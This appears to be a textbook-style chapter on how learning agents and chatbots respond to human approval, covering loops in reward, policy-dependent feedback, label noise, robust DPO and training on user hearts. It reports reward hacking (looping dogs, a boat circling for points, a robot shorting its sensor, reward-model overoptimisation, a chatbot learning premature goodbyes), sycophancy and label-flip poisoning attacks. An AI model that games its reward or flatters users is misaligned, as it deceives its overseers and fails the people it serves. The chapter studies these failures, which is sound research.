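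Knox and Stone recommend myopic agents for practical use and far-sighted ones for research. The experiments behind this advice used only one small maze and one simulated car, but both results support it, and the arithmetic of the loop does not depend on either task.

### Praise as a comment

People give rewards that an agent can keep collecting by going in circles. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) argue in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that this happens because people use rewards to comment on actions. Someone who gives a dog a biscuit for making the correct turn means "that was right", and has not worked out how many biscuits the dog could get by making the same turn all afternoon.

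They compared two kinds of learner. A *reward-maximising* learner adds up biscuits. An *action-signalling* learner treats each biscuit as evidence about which policy the trainer is trying to teach, and updates its belief in each possible policy π* using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\text{feedback} \mid \text{actions}, \pi^*)\,P(\pi^*)$$

This second learner would take praise for stepping back towards the water only as a sign that the step was right, so it would gain nothing by moving away to be praised for returning.

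Ho and colleagues tested which kind of learner people's feedback suits, using a garden of nine tiles. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left and should walk up two tiles and right two tiles into the house, avoiding the four flower-bed tiles. After each step, the trainer gives feedback on a slider that runs from "a mild but uncomfortable shock" (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to "a few delicious treats" (+1). They had first reported this task in 2015, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*.

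In the first experiment, 39 trainers each gave feedback on 24 single steps, each taken by a different dog, which covered every possible move. The feedback along a loop up the path, down through the flowers and back to the start added up to +1.20 on average. When asked about trade-offs, 35 of the 39 trainers thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. Judged by each trainer's own answers to such questions, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would find worthwhile.

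Only 15 of the 39 trainers clearly followed the pattern that the communication theory predicts, rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house. Neither theory had predicted this, and it creates even easier loops, because a dog can keep earning reward by walking up and down the path. These trainers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or may have assumed that the dog could tell path from flowers.

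A biscuit might seem more like a reward than praise does, so Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a slider with only physical consequences, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 a slider with only words, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Thirty-six people in the first group and 35 in the second created positive circuits.

A second set of experiments tested whether trainers remove the loops once a dog has learned the task. People watched one dog improve over several days, though its moves were fixed in advance. After two perfect days, the dog walked the loop and earned +0.67 on average. In a version with seven perfect days, the total dropped to +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. By then, trainers had reduced their rewards for the early steps along the path but had not stopped giving them.

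In the hardest test, the dogs actually learned. Each of 180 people trained one dog for ten days, with at most ten steps a day. Four versions of the dog maximised reward in different ways, and two inferred what the trainer wanted. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two that inferred the trainer's wishes reliably went into the house. The others tended to stay outside collecting praise. In simulations, a program that rewarded only entering the house and punished mistakes could teach every version, but people did not find this solution. They gave the reward-maximising dogs no less praise for the early steps, and they gave slightly more to the dogs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. Results were similar with dogs that never made random moves and with learners drawn as preschool children.

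These results are stronger evidence about which learner suits people than about what people have in mind. Someone who thought of biscuits as reward to be added up, but did not foresee the loop, would have set the sliders in the first experiment the same way. But in the later experiments, trainers watched their dogs pace for days and kept rewarding the pacing. Whatever trainers intend, designers probably can't rely on them to notice the loop and fix it.

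### Praise for getting better

In these experiments, rewards shrank as the dog improved. Trainers may have been getting tired or comparing each action with what the dog usually did. TAMER and Ho's action-signalling learner both assume that approval depends only on whether an action is good. Approval that also depends on the learner's current habits is called *policy-dependent*.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, James MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Online trainers had to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. Each trainer saw three runs. In the first two, the dog either crossed the green tiles, took a safe but roundabout route or took the best route. In the last run, it always took the roundabout route, which was therefore an improvement, no change or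 a decline. The table shows the trainers' feedback for the first step of the last run, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Earlier behaviour | Last run by comparison | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green tiles | Better | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the roundabout route | The same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | Worse | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been worse before tended to praise the same step in the same place that the rest tended to punish. Everyone had watched the same number of runs, so tiredness can't explain the difference.

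MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the *advantage function*, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour in that situation:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here Q is the value of the action and V is the value of the state, both under the current policy π. Suppose crossing the green tiles is worth 0, the roundabout route 6, and the best route 10.

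| The dog's current habit | Value of the habit | Advantage of the roundabout route | Advantage of the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the green tiles | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Takes the roundabout route | 6 | 0 | +4 |
| Takes the best route | 10 | −4 | 0 |

The dog first earns praise for the roundabout route, then nothing, then punishment, although the route's quality never changes. Praise for good habits also fades. If the dog takes the best route half the time and the roundabout route otherwise, the best route has an advantage of 2. If it takes the best route nine times in ten, the advantage is 0.4, and once it always takes the best route, the advantage is 0.

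Animal trainers do much of this deliberately. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that textbooks on behaviour modification recommend reducing praise as a habit forms, giving more praise for bigger improvements, and rewarding an imperfect step at first but punishing it once the learner has moved beyond it. Fading praise saves effort and means training needs no formal end.

The formula doesn't fit the dog experiment perfectly. A dog that has always taken the roundabout route should get 0 for taking it again, but trainers gave it −18.3. They also punished the declining dog no more than the steady one, although the formula predicts they would. Perhaps people compare an action partly with the learner's past and partly with what they asked for. The experiment is good evidence that people reward improvement, but much weaker evidence that they follow this formula.

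### Learning from a comparison

COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", is the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea. It doesn't estimate how much reward each action will bring. It uses each piece of feedback f directly to make the action just taken more or less likely:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The numbers θ determine how likely the agent is to choose each action, α is the learning rate, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely. θ moves in that direction if f is positive and in the opposite direction if f is negative. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for frequent actions having more chances to collect feedback.

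Suppose a robot trained with COACH can stay or go, starts with an even chance of each, and learns at α = 1 with a separate preference score for each action. The chance of staying depends on the gap between the two scores, by the same S-shaped formula as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the robot stays and gets +1, its chance of staying rises from 50% to 73%. A second +1 brings it to 82%. If the trainer then gives only +0.2, the chance still rises, to 83%. If the trainer instead gives nothing, the chance remains at 82%, so the robot keeps the habit without further praise.

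If people's feedback equals the advantage, this rule is a standard reinforcement learning method that moves towards a policy no small change can improve, though a better one may exist. Trainers can't see the agent's policy and have to judge it from behaviour, but they seem able to do so. In the second set of dog experiments by Ho and colleagues, people's daily ratings of the dog's ability correlated at 0.95 with how often it was programmed to choose correctly.

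### How faint praise destroys a good habit

TAMER responds very differently to fading praise. It treats each signal as a measurement of the fixed reward that this action deserves, and moves its estimate towards the latest measurement.

Suppose a trainer has used bursts of rapid presses to praise a robot for staying still, and the robot's estimate for staying is now 4. Its estimate for moving forward is 3, so it stays. The trainer is satisfied and gives a single press, worth +1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for staying drops halfway towards 1, to 2.5. Moving forward now has the higher estimate, so the robot moves. The trainer meant "yes, still right", but the press was worth 3 less than the robot's estimate, and this error of −3 had the effect of a punishment.

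MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot. They used TAMER to teach it to move forward when it saw a cylinder and, with many rapid rewards, to stay when it saw a pink ball. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

In that example, silence would have been safer than faint praise, because TAMER usually skips its update when the trainer gives no feedback. But Knox and Stone's frogs updated at every step, whether or not they received a reward. Such a learner treats silence as a reward of 0, so a habit that people have stopped praising weakens a little each time the agent performs it.

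### Tests that limit COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues tried to teach the robot five behaviours, such as following the ball or going back and forth between two objects. COACH learned all five, each in less than two minutes, while TAMER learned three. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used fading and graded praise, which COACH was designed to handle.

A comparison in a simulated maze gives a more balanced picture. It used programs in place of the trainer to give three kinds of feedback. "Task" feedback rewards only reaching the goal and penalises entering forbidden cells. "Action" feedback also praises each correct move, and "improvement" feedback follows the advantage function. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that adds up future reward.

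| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learns well | Can fail to learn | Poor, unless feedback also reaches earlier moves |
| Action | Fails because of positive circuits | Learns best | Learns almost as well |
| Improvement | Struggles, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | Starts very badly, with 29% of runs never improving | Learns best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was built for. COACH was the most robust of the three, since it also coped with a trainer who praised every correct move. It learned reasonably well from task feedback too, though more slowly than Q-learning, once it kept a fading record of recent moves so that a late reward could apply to earlier ones. No person gave any of the feedback, so these results don't show which row real trainers belong in.

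Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested COACH on a harder task, in which a Minecraft agent had to walk to a gold block using only the image on its screen. The original COACH sometimes completed the task but did not generalise, and in some episodes it never reached the block. Occasionally it got stuck repeating a single action, and no amount of punishment could change this.

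The update rule can lock an agent into one choice. In the stay-or-go example, a robot that stays 99.9% of the time barely changes when the trainer punishes it for staying, because the gradient is close to zero when a choice is almost certain. It would take about 500 punishments of −1 to bring the chance of staying back to 50%. Arumugam and colleagues instead suspected that the cause was mapping detailed images directly to a few actions.

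Their own version, Deep COACH, uses a neural network and adds a bonus for keeping the probabilities of the actions close together, so that a few signals can change the agent's preferred action. It also stores stretches of behaviour that ended in feedback and learns from them repeatedly. With fewer than 100 signals, it learned in 10 to 15 minutes to find the block and, in a second task, to walk around the edge of the room. Deep TAMER also learned to find the block, but it needed many signals before its behaviour changed, and in some runs it permanently forgot what it had learned. Deep COACH sometimes forgot too, but usually recovered.

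Feedback tapered off as the agent improved, as the theory of policy-dependent feedback predicts. But the trainers were two of the researchers and knew the theory. They also gave mostly punishment at the start of the block task, whereas trainers are usually biased towards praise. Experts who know what an algorithm needs may therefore train it differently from the general public. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with ordinary users to future work.

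### What silence means

Dog trainers often reward good behaviour with treats and rarely punish. When such a trainer withholds a treat, the silence means "wrong", whereas silence from a trainer who speaks up only about mistakes means "right".

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied how people use silence when teaching a virtual agent a simple behaviour. They classified 227 training sessions by whether the person responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether they responded to more than half of the incorrect ones.

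| Strategy | Responds to correct actions | Responds to incorrect actions | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Usually | Seldom | 125 |
| Balanced | Usually | Usually | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Seldom | Usually | 6 |
| Inactive | Seldom | Seldom | 3 |

So in more than half of the sessions, silence was a hint that the agent had done something wrong, and an agent that ignores silence loses this information.

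Loftin and colleagues capture a trainer's strategy in two numbers. The trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action she considers correct and μ₋ after one she considers incorrect, and she misjudges an action with probability ε. The chance of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = \varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-$$

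A reward-focused trainer with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 is silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones. If the agent thought an action equally likely to be right or wrong, her silence lowers the chance that it was right from 50% to 18%. With a punishment-focused trainer, whose μ₊ and μ₋ are swapped, the same silence raises the chance to 82%. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence carries no information.

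Their first algorithm, SABL, interprets silence using the trainer's known strategy, and their second, I-SABL, works out that strategy during training. In user studies, both learned from less feedback than algorithms that treated feedback as a number to maximise. An earlier paper, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin and colleagues, 2014), reports that both also learned faster. Its user studies used a task in which actions do not affect later situations, so an agent could not walk in circles or set itself up for later praise. The paper tested the algorithms on tasks with a sequence of actions only with simulated trainers.

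Policy-dependent feedback complicates this use of silence. SABL assumes that the way a trainer responds does not depend on how well the agent is doing. But if a reward-focused trainer stops praising a behavior once it is reliable, her silence now means "as usual" instead of "wrong". COACH would leave the behavior unchanged. An agent that correctly identified her strategy at the start but never revised it would treat each silence as evidence against the behavior, and might abandon it just when she had stopped watching for mistakes.

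## How much error in approval can a learner tolerate?

The trainer in Loftin and colleagues' model sometimes mistakes a correct action for an incorrect one. The harm from such errors depends partly on how common they are, but more on whether they follow a pattern. *Random error* affects all actions equally, as when a finger slips onto the wrong key. *Systematic error* favours some actions over others, as when a labeller prefers a confident answer to a correct one. A learner can average out random error by collecting more approval signals, but not systematic error.

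### Random error

Suppose a trainer gives +1 or −1, and a fault flips the signal with probability ε, whatever the action was. If an action would have earned an average of m, the learner receives an average of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,m + \varepsilon\,(-m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,m$$

If 30% of signals are flipped, an action whose approval should average 0.5 averages 0.2 instead, and one that should average 0.1 averages 0.04. All averages shrink by the same factor, so the best action still ranks first as long as the fraction of flipped signals, ε, is below one half. At one half the signal carries no information, and above it the ranking reverses.

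A smaller difference takes more data to detect. The scatter of an average falls with the square root of the number of signals, so detecting a difference 0.4 times as large takes roughly 6.25 times as many signals (1/0.4²).

| Signals flipped | Share of the difference that remains | Data needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
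| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

The same factor appears in a proof about language models. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) sets an upper limit on how far a model can fall short of the best one when some of its training comparisons are randomly flipped. The limit grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so keeping it as low as it would be without flips takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. The proof covers a simplified type of model and a training method that corrects for the flips.

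Without a correction, flips also distort the size of the rewards that a learner infers from comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, people choose an answer with a one-point lead 73% of the time. If 30% of choices are flipped, the figure drops to 59%, which looks like a lead of 0.37 points. A three-point lead looks like 0.76 points. The ranking stays the same, but three one-point advantages now appear to outweigh one three-point advantage when they should equal it, which matters to an agent that adds up rewards over many steps.

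### When more data makes things worse

Suppose that people approve of a wrong but pleasing answer 80% of the time and of the right answer 60% of the time. After ten ratings of each, the right answer has more approvals in about one case in ten. After a hundred, it has more in fewer than one case in a thousand. Collecting more ratings therefore makes the learner more likely to rank the wrong answer first. Errors of this kind can make chatbots sycophantic.

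Adding random flips to these ratings makes the problem harder to see but doesn't solve it. If each rating is flipped with probability ε = 0.3, the approval rates become 62% and 54%, so the learner takes longer to settle on the wrong answer. If an engineer then corrects for the flips, the estimated rates return to about 80% and 60%, and the wrong answer is still ahead.

### Teachers who make mistakes

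Most experiments on noisy approval use a program as the teacher, because the researchers then know exactly which labels are wrong. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of simulated teachers who compare clips of a robot's behaviour. Besides a perfect teacher, the set includes:

- one who picks the worse clip 10% of the time;
- one who errs more often when the clips are close in quality;
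- one who gives more weight to the end of each clip;
- one who declines to judge when neither clip shows much good behaviour;
- one who calls a tie when the clips are nearly equal.

Two leading algorithms of the time learned fairly well from teachers who sometimes declined to choose between two clips or called them tied, but often did poorly with teachers who sometimes picked the worse clip. On the hard task of making a four-legged robot walk, they learned better from teachers who could decline or call ties than from teachers who always chose, and always chose correctly. Letting trainers say "I can't tell" is therefore a simple precaution.

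RIME (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an algorithm designed for noisy comparisons, checks each label against the reward model's current prediction. It learns from labels that roughly agree with the prediction and ignores those that clash with it, unless the reward model gives the labelled choice less than one chance in a thousand, in which case RIME reverses the label. The table shows averages over five runs, and results varied a great deal between runs.

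| Task | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs (score) | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Walking on four legs (score) | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Pressing a button (success rate) | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

By the arithmetic above, a learner needs four times as many comparisons with 30% wrong labels as with 10%, so it makes sense that doubling the number of comparisons recovered only part of the loss.

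Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students with no background in robotics to teach the simulated Hopper robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' choices contradicted a reward formula that experts had written for the task. With RIME, the robot still learned to do several flips in a row from only 100 comparisons. This would be surprising if the students had erred at random, because a 40% rate of random error multiplies the data needed by 25. Many of the disagreements probably concerned clips of similar quality, where a wrong label does little harm.

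RIME's filter relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. A bias that labellers share is a general pattern, unlike an accidental mislabel. If most labellers prefer a flashy flip to a safe one, the reward model will learn that preference early, and the filter may then discard the labels of the few who disagreed.

### Reading approval from the brain

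Error can also arise when a machine misreads a person's correct judgment. Electrodes on the scalp can detect an *error-related potential*, a brain response to seeing something go wrong. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), a decoder estimated the probability of this response, and the robot received one minus that probability as a reward. For most of the 12 participants, the decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time.

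A simulated robot arm had to move a can to a target without hitting the objects around it. Late in training, an arm rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions almost never succeeded. Adding the decoded brain signal raised the success rate to 39%, compared with 54% for an arm with a detailed hand-written reward.

Kim and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for the brain signal, and 0.7 gave the best results. If the decoder errs at random 30% of the time, its signal keeps only 40% of its strength. At a weight of 0.1, the signal would then be very small compared with the task's own rewards. A higher weight makes up for this loss, but it would also strengthen any systematic error.

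The software replayed recordings of people watching a different robot, so nobody reacted to the simulated arm itself. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn from a poor decoder, but it provides little evidence of what people would think of the arm's movements.

### Noise in language model training

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran similar tests on summaries and dialogue. They treated a large reward model's choices as correct, corrupted them at rates from 5% to 50%, and trained a smaller language model on the results. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

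Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. The steep fall near 50% is expected, because the data needed quadruples between 40% and 45% noise.

Three kinds of labelling error did similar harm when they occurred at equal rates: labels flipped at a fixed rate, labels that were wrong more often for close pairs, and labels from a reward model with random errors added to its scores. None of these errors consistently favoured one type of answer, so the result doesn't extend to shared biases.

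Two standard precautions, a stronger KL penalty and more *dropout* (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), did not help. Discarding the comparisons a model was least confident about helped with some types of noise.

### Losses that correct for flipped labels

A training loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues changed the loss used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If ℓ(A ≻ B) is the ordinary loss for a label that prefers A to B, their version is

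$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(A \succ B) - \varepsilon\,\ell(B \succ A)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

When A is truly better and random flips reverse the label with probability ε, the average of this expression is exactly ℓ(A ≻ B), the loss from a clean label. The formula depends on ε, which nobody knows for real data, so engineers have to try several values and keep the one that works best on comparisons held back from training.

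The gains from such losses can be modest. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), the share of preferences that ordinary DPO got right fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as flipped labels rose from none to 40%. The paper's own variant, Dr. DPO, was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy fell almost as much, from 66.2% to 58.8%.

*ROPO* (2024) describes random label flips at a single rate as the standard assumption in this work. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls that assumption ungrounded, because labellers err more on some material than on other material. Its method estimates a separate flip probability for each pair of answers from their length, how predictable their text is and how far apart the model rates them. The method ignores a pair when this probability is one half and can reverse the label when it is higher.

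Even this method cannot learn that labellers favour the longer answer, which is an important type of bias. It uses the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference, but not which answer is longer. It can still learn that labels on long pairs are unreliable.

Deliberate sabotage is even harder to tolerate. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), an attacker can steer a model towards chosen behaviour by flipping a small, carefully selected set of labels, so a low overall error rate gives little reassurance. The paper proposes losses that tolerate a limited number of flips, whichever labels are flipped. This protects against a few malicious labels but not against a bias that most labellers share.

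More data, loss functions that assume a fixed rate of flipped labels, and filters like RIME's help only with random error, because they all rely on the broad pattern in the labels being correct.

### How often people agree

OpenAI's training labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 73% of the time. Suppose each comparison has a right answer and each labeller independently gets it wrong with probability ε. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

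$$\text{agreement} = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

An agreement of 73% then implies that each labeller errs about 16% of the time, which roughly doubles the data needed. Other estimates are higher. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that crowd workers disagreed with reference judgments in 19% to 37% of cases, and put the usual noise in training comparisons at 20% to 40%.

These agreement figures can make error look larger or smaller than it is. Some disagreement is not error, because one person may reasonably want a short answer and another a long one. But two labellers who fall for the same confidently stated mistake count as agreeing, so high agreement is evidence of low random error but doesn't rule out a large systematic error.

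### What users' reactions are worth

People who chat with a language model often react to its answers without being asked. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative.

Praise was rare and did not reliably indicate quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found users praising the model for complying with improper requests. In one of their two collections, many users praised the model to encourage it to do something harmful. This error is systematic because the praise favours the answers that a developer wants to prevent.

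Software also has trouble recognising feedback. When Liu and colleagues had a model sort messages into praise, complaint or neither, it matched their labels 55% of the time.

They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give more answers like those that drew praise and fewer like those that drew complaints. Vicuna did not improve noticeably on a set of short questions, and its score on a harder set fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one collection and to 24.3 with the other. Mistral improved on the short questions.

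In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that user feedback is too noisy to be useful. They asked models to revise answers with and without seeing the user's complaint, and an AI judge checked whether each revision fixed the problem.

| Answers and model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
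|---|---|---|
| Deliberately corrupted answers, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Deliberately corrupted answers, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

In some real conversations, only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem. An AI judge that compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint chose the fixed one in only 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Researchers who use such a judge to measure whether feedback helps will underestimate its benefit.

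The results for corrupted answers are more convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong with the answers, although a model wrote the complaints. For real conversations, the judge's verdicts on whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with a human check. Testing whether a revision addresses the complaint also favors revisions written with the complaint in view.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the wording of a complaint helps a model fix the answer it refers to, whereas Liu and colleagues found that knowing only whether a reaction was good or bad is a poor basis for training. Even good complaints don't always generalise, and only 47.9% of the feedback in the real conversations applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has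 not shown that the first recipe was bad.

### When the learner searches for errors

Even random errors in a reward model do more damage once an algorithm starts searching for high scores, because the search picks out the answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a model writes 100 answers whose true quality has a standard deviation of one point, and the reward model's errors have the same standard deviation. The top-scoring answer will score about 3.5 points above average but will be only about 1.8 points better than average.

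In this example the search still helps. But if the reward model greatly overrates a few bad answers, a harder search will eventually find them, and true quality will fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this *reward-model overoptimisation*.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it at OpenAI in 2022. A large "gold" reward model took the place of people and labelled comparisons, from which the researchers trained smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones and scored the results with the gold one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas described the gold score:

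$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The formula on the left applies when a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The one on the right applies to reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. In the formula on the left, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty offered little benefit beyond that of stopping early.

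One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers that they score differently. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tried this with 25% of the training labels flipped. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for differences between scores, nearly eliminated overoptimisation when the program picked the best of n answers. With reinforcement learning, achieving this also required a small KL penalty. The same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that using several reward models reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it, because all the models sometimes made the same mistake. Comparing scores can expose errors that come from chance differences in training, but not errors that all the models learned from the same biased labels.

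### Checking approval against other sources

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied rewards that are wrong in only some situations. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. In another, a real program playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. Raising the reward through behaviour that does not serve the task objective is called *reward hacking*.

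They proved that no agent can reliably avoid such traps if any true reward and any corruption are possible. For every world the agent might be in, there is a mirror world where each true reward r, on a scale from 0 to 1, is replaced by 1 − r and the corruption hides the difference. The agent sees the same signals in both worlds and behaves the same way, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. For example, it can't tell from the signals whether showering is bad and baking cakes is good, or the reverse.

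The proof depends on allowing every possible corruption, far more than a designer usually has to worry about. But a limit on corruption is not enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues also considered an agent that knows only a few situations are corrupt and treats reward as evidence of what is good. It can still do almost as badly as possible, because it learns about each situation only by being in it, where it has no way to tell that the sensor is broken.

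The solution is to let the agent learn about a situation from outside it. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. If at most q places give corrupt reports, the agent can take a majority vote among more than 2q places, so three reports are enough when one may be wrong. A single source known to be reliable, such as a careful human evaluation in the laboratory, is also enough.

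This works for a broken sensor because the fault depends on where the robot is when it gets the report. A labeller who likes flattery makes the same mistake everywhere, and a majority of such labellers will repeat it. Everitt and colleagues accept that human misjudgment needs different assumptions. For approval, an extra source therefore helps only if it has different faults. For example, a program can run code that a labeller found convincing but did not test. Adding more labellers does not help if they all lack the same information.

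Where no such check exists, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among all the options above a reward threshold instead of taking the highest. This protects the agent only when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. They tested it in a grid of 25 tiles, where one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and good tiles were worth 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard Q-learning agent and a quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 both collected an apparent reward of 0.92 per step, but the true reward was 0.01 for the Q-learning agent and 0.77 for the quantilising agent. With only one good tile, the quantilising agent's true reward fell to 0.05.

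## What do chatbots learn from their users' approval?

A popular chatbot can collect reactions from millions of people. Averaging them reduces random error but not systematic error. Users tend to react at particular moments, so the chatbot can credit their approval to the wrong message. They also like being told that they are right, which can bias their approval.

### Training a chatbot on hearts

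Meta tried training its chatbot, Meta AI, on the heart emojis that users can attach to a reply by pressing and holding it (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). About one reply in a thousand gets a heart.

Hearts were chosen partly because people who gave them tended to come back. When the share of replies a person hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation. People who enjoy the chatbot both give hearts and return, so getting more hearts from the same people won't necessarily bring them back.

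The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They counted a reply without a heart as 0, although many people who like a reply presumably don't react to it. The reward model ranked a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version had produced. But it was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals because users rarely heart a refusal.

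Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger language model. In all three, training gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, both scored by reward models trained on annotators' judgments. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. The researchers randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
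|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts received, compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the other. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. That calculation treats every reply as independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the true interval is probably wider and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The larger gain is much harder to explain by chance.

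Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero. The differences between scores are more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a lead of 0.25 points means that people would judge a typical baseline reply more helpful than a typical aggressive one about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%.

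The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

### Why the model learned to say goodbye

Training on hearts also taught the model to end conversations that were not over. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

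Users often show approval by giving a heart as they leave, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to get one. A person who has enjoyed a conversation says thanks, the chatbot says goodbye, and the person gives the goodbye a heart. The heart is for the conversation, but because of its timing, the reward model learned to associate hearts with farewells, and the language model learned to produce farewells.

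TAMER's rule for dividing credit handles a delay of about a second, but a user may be approving of something the chatbot did many messages earlier. The reward model's input includes up to ten earlier turns, but training adjusts only the reply being scored.

The goodbyes are the most visible fault, but they explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. Replies containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If each extra reply was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart, they raised the total by about 2%. Most of the rest of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. It is unclear from the hearts alone whether that tone served people better or was a subtler form of reward hacking.

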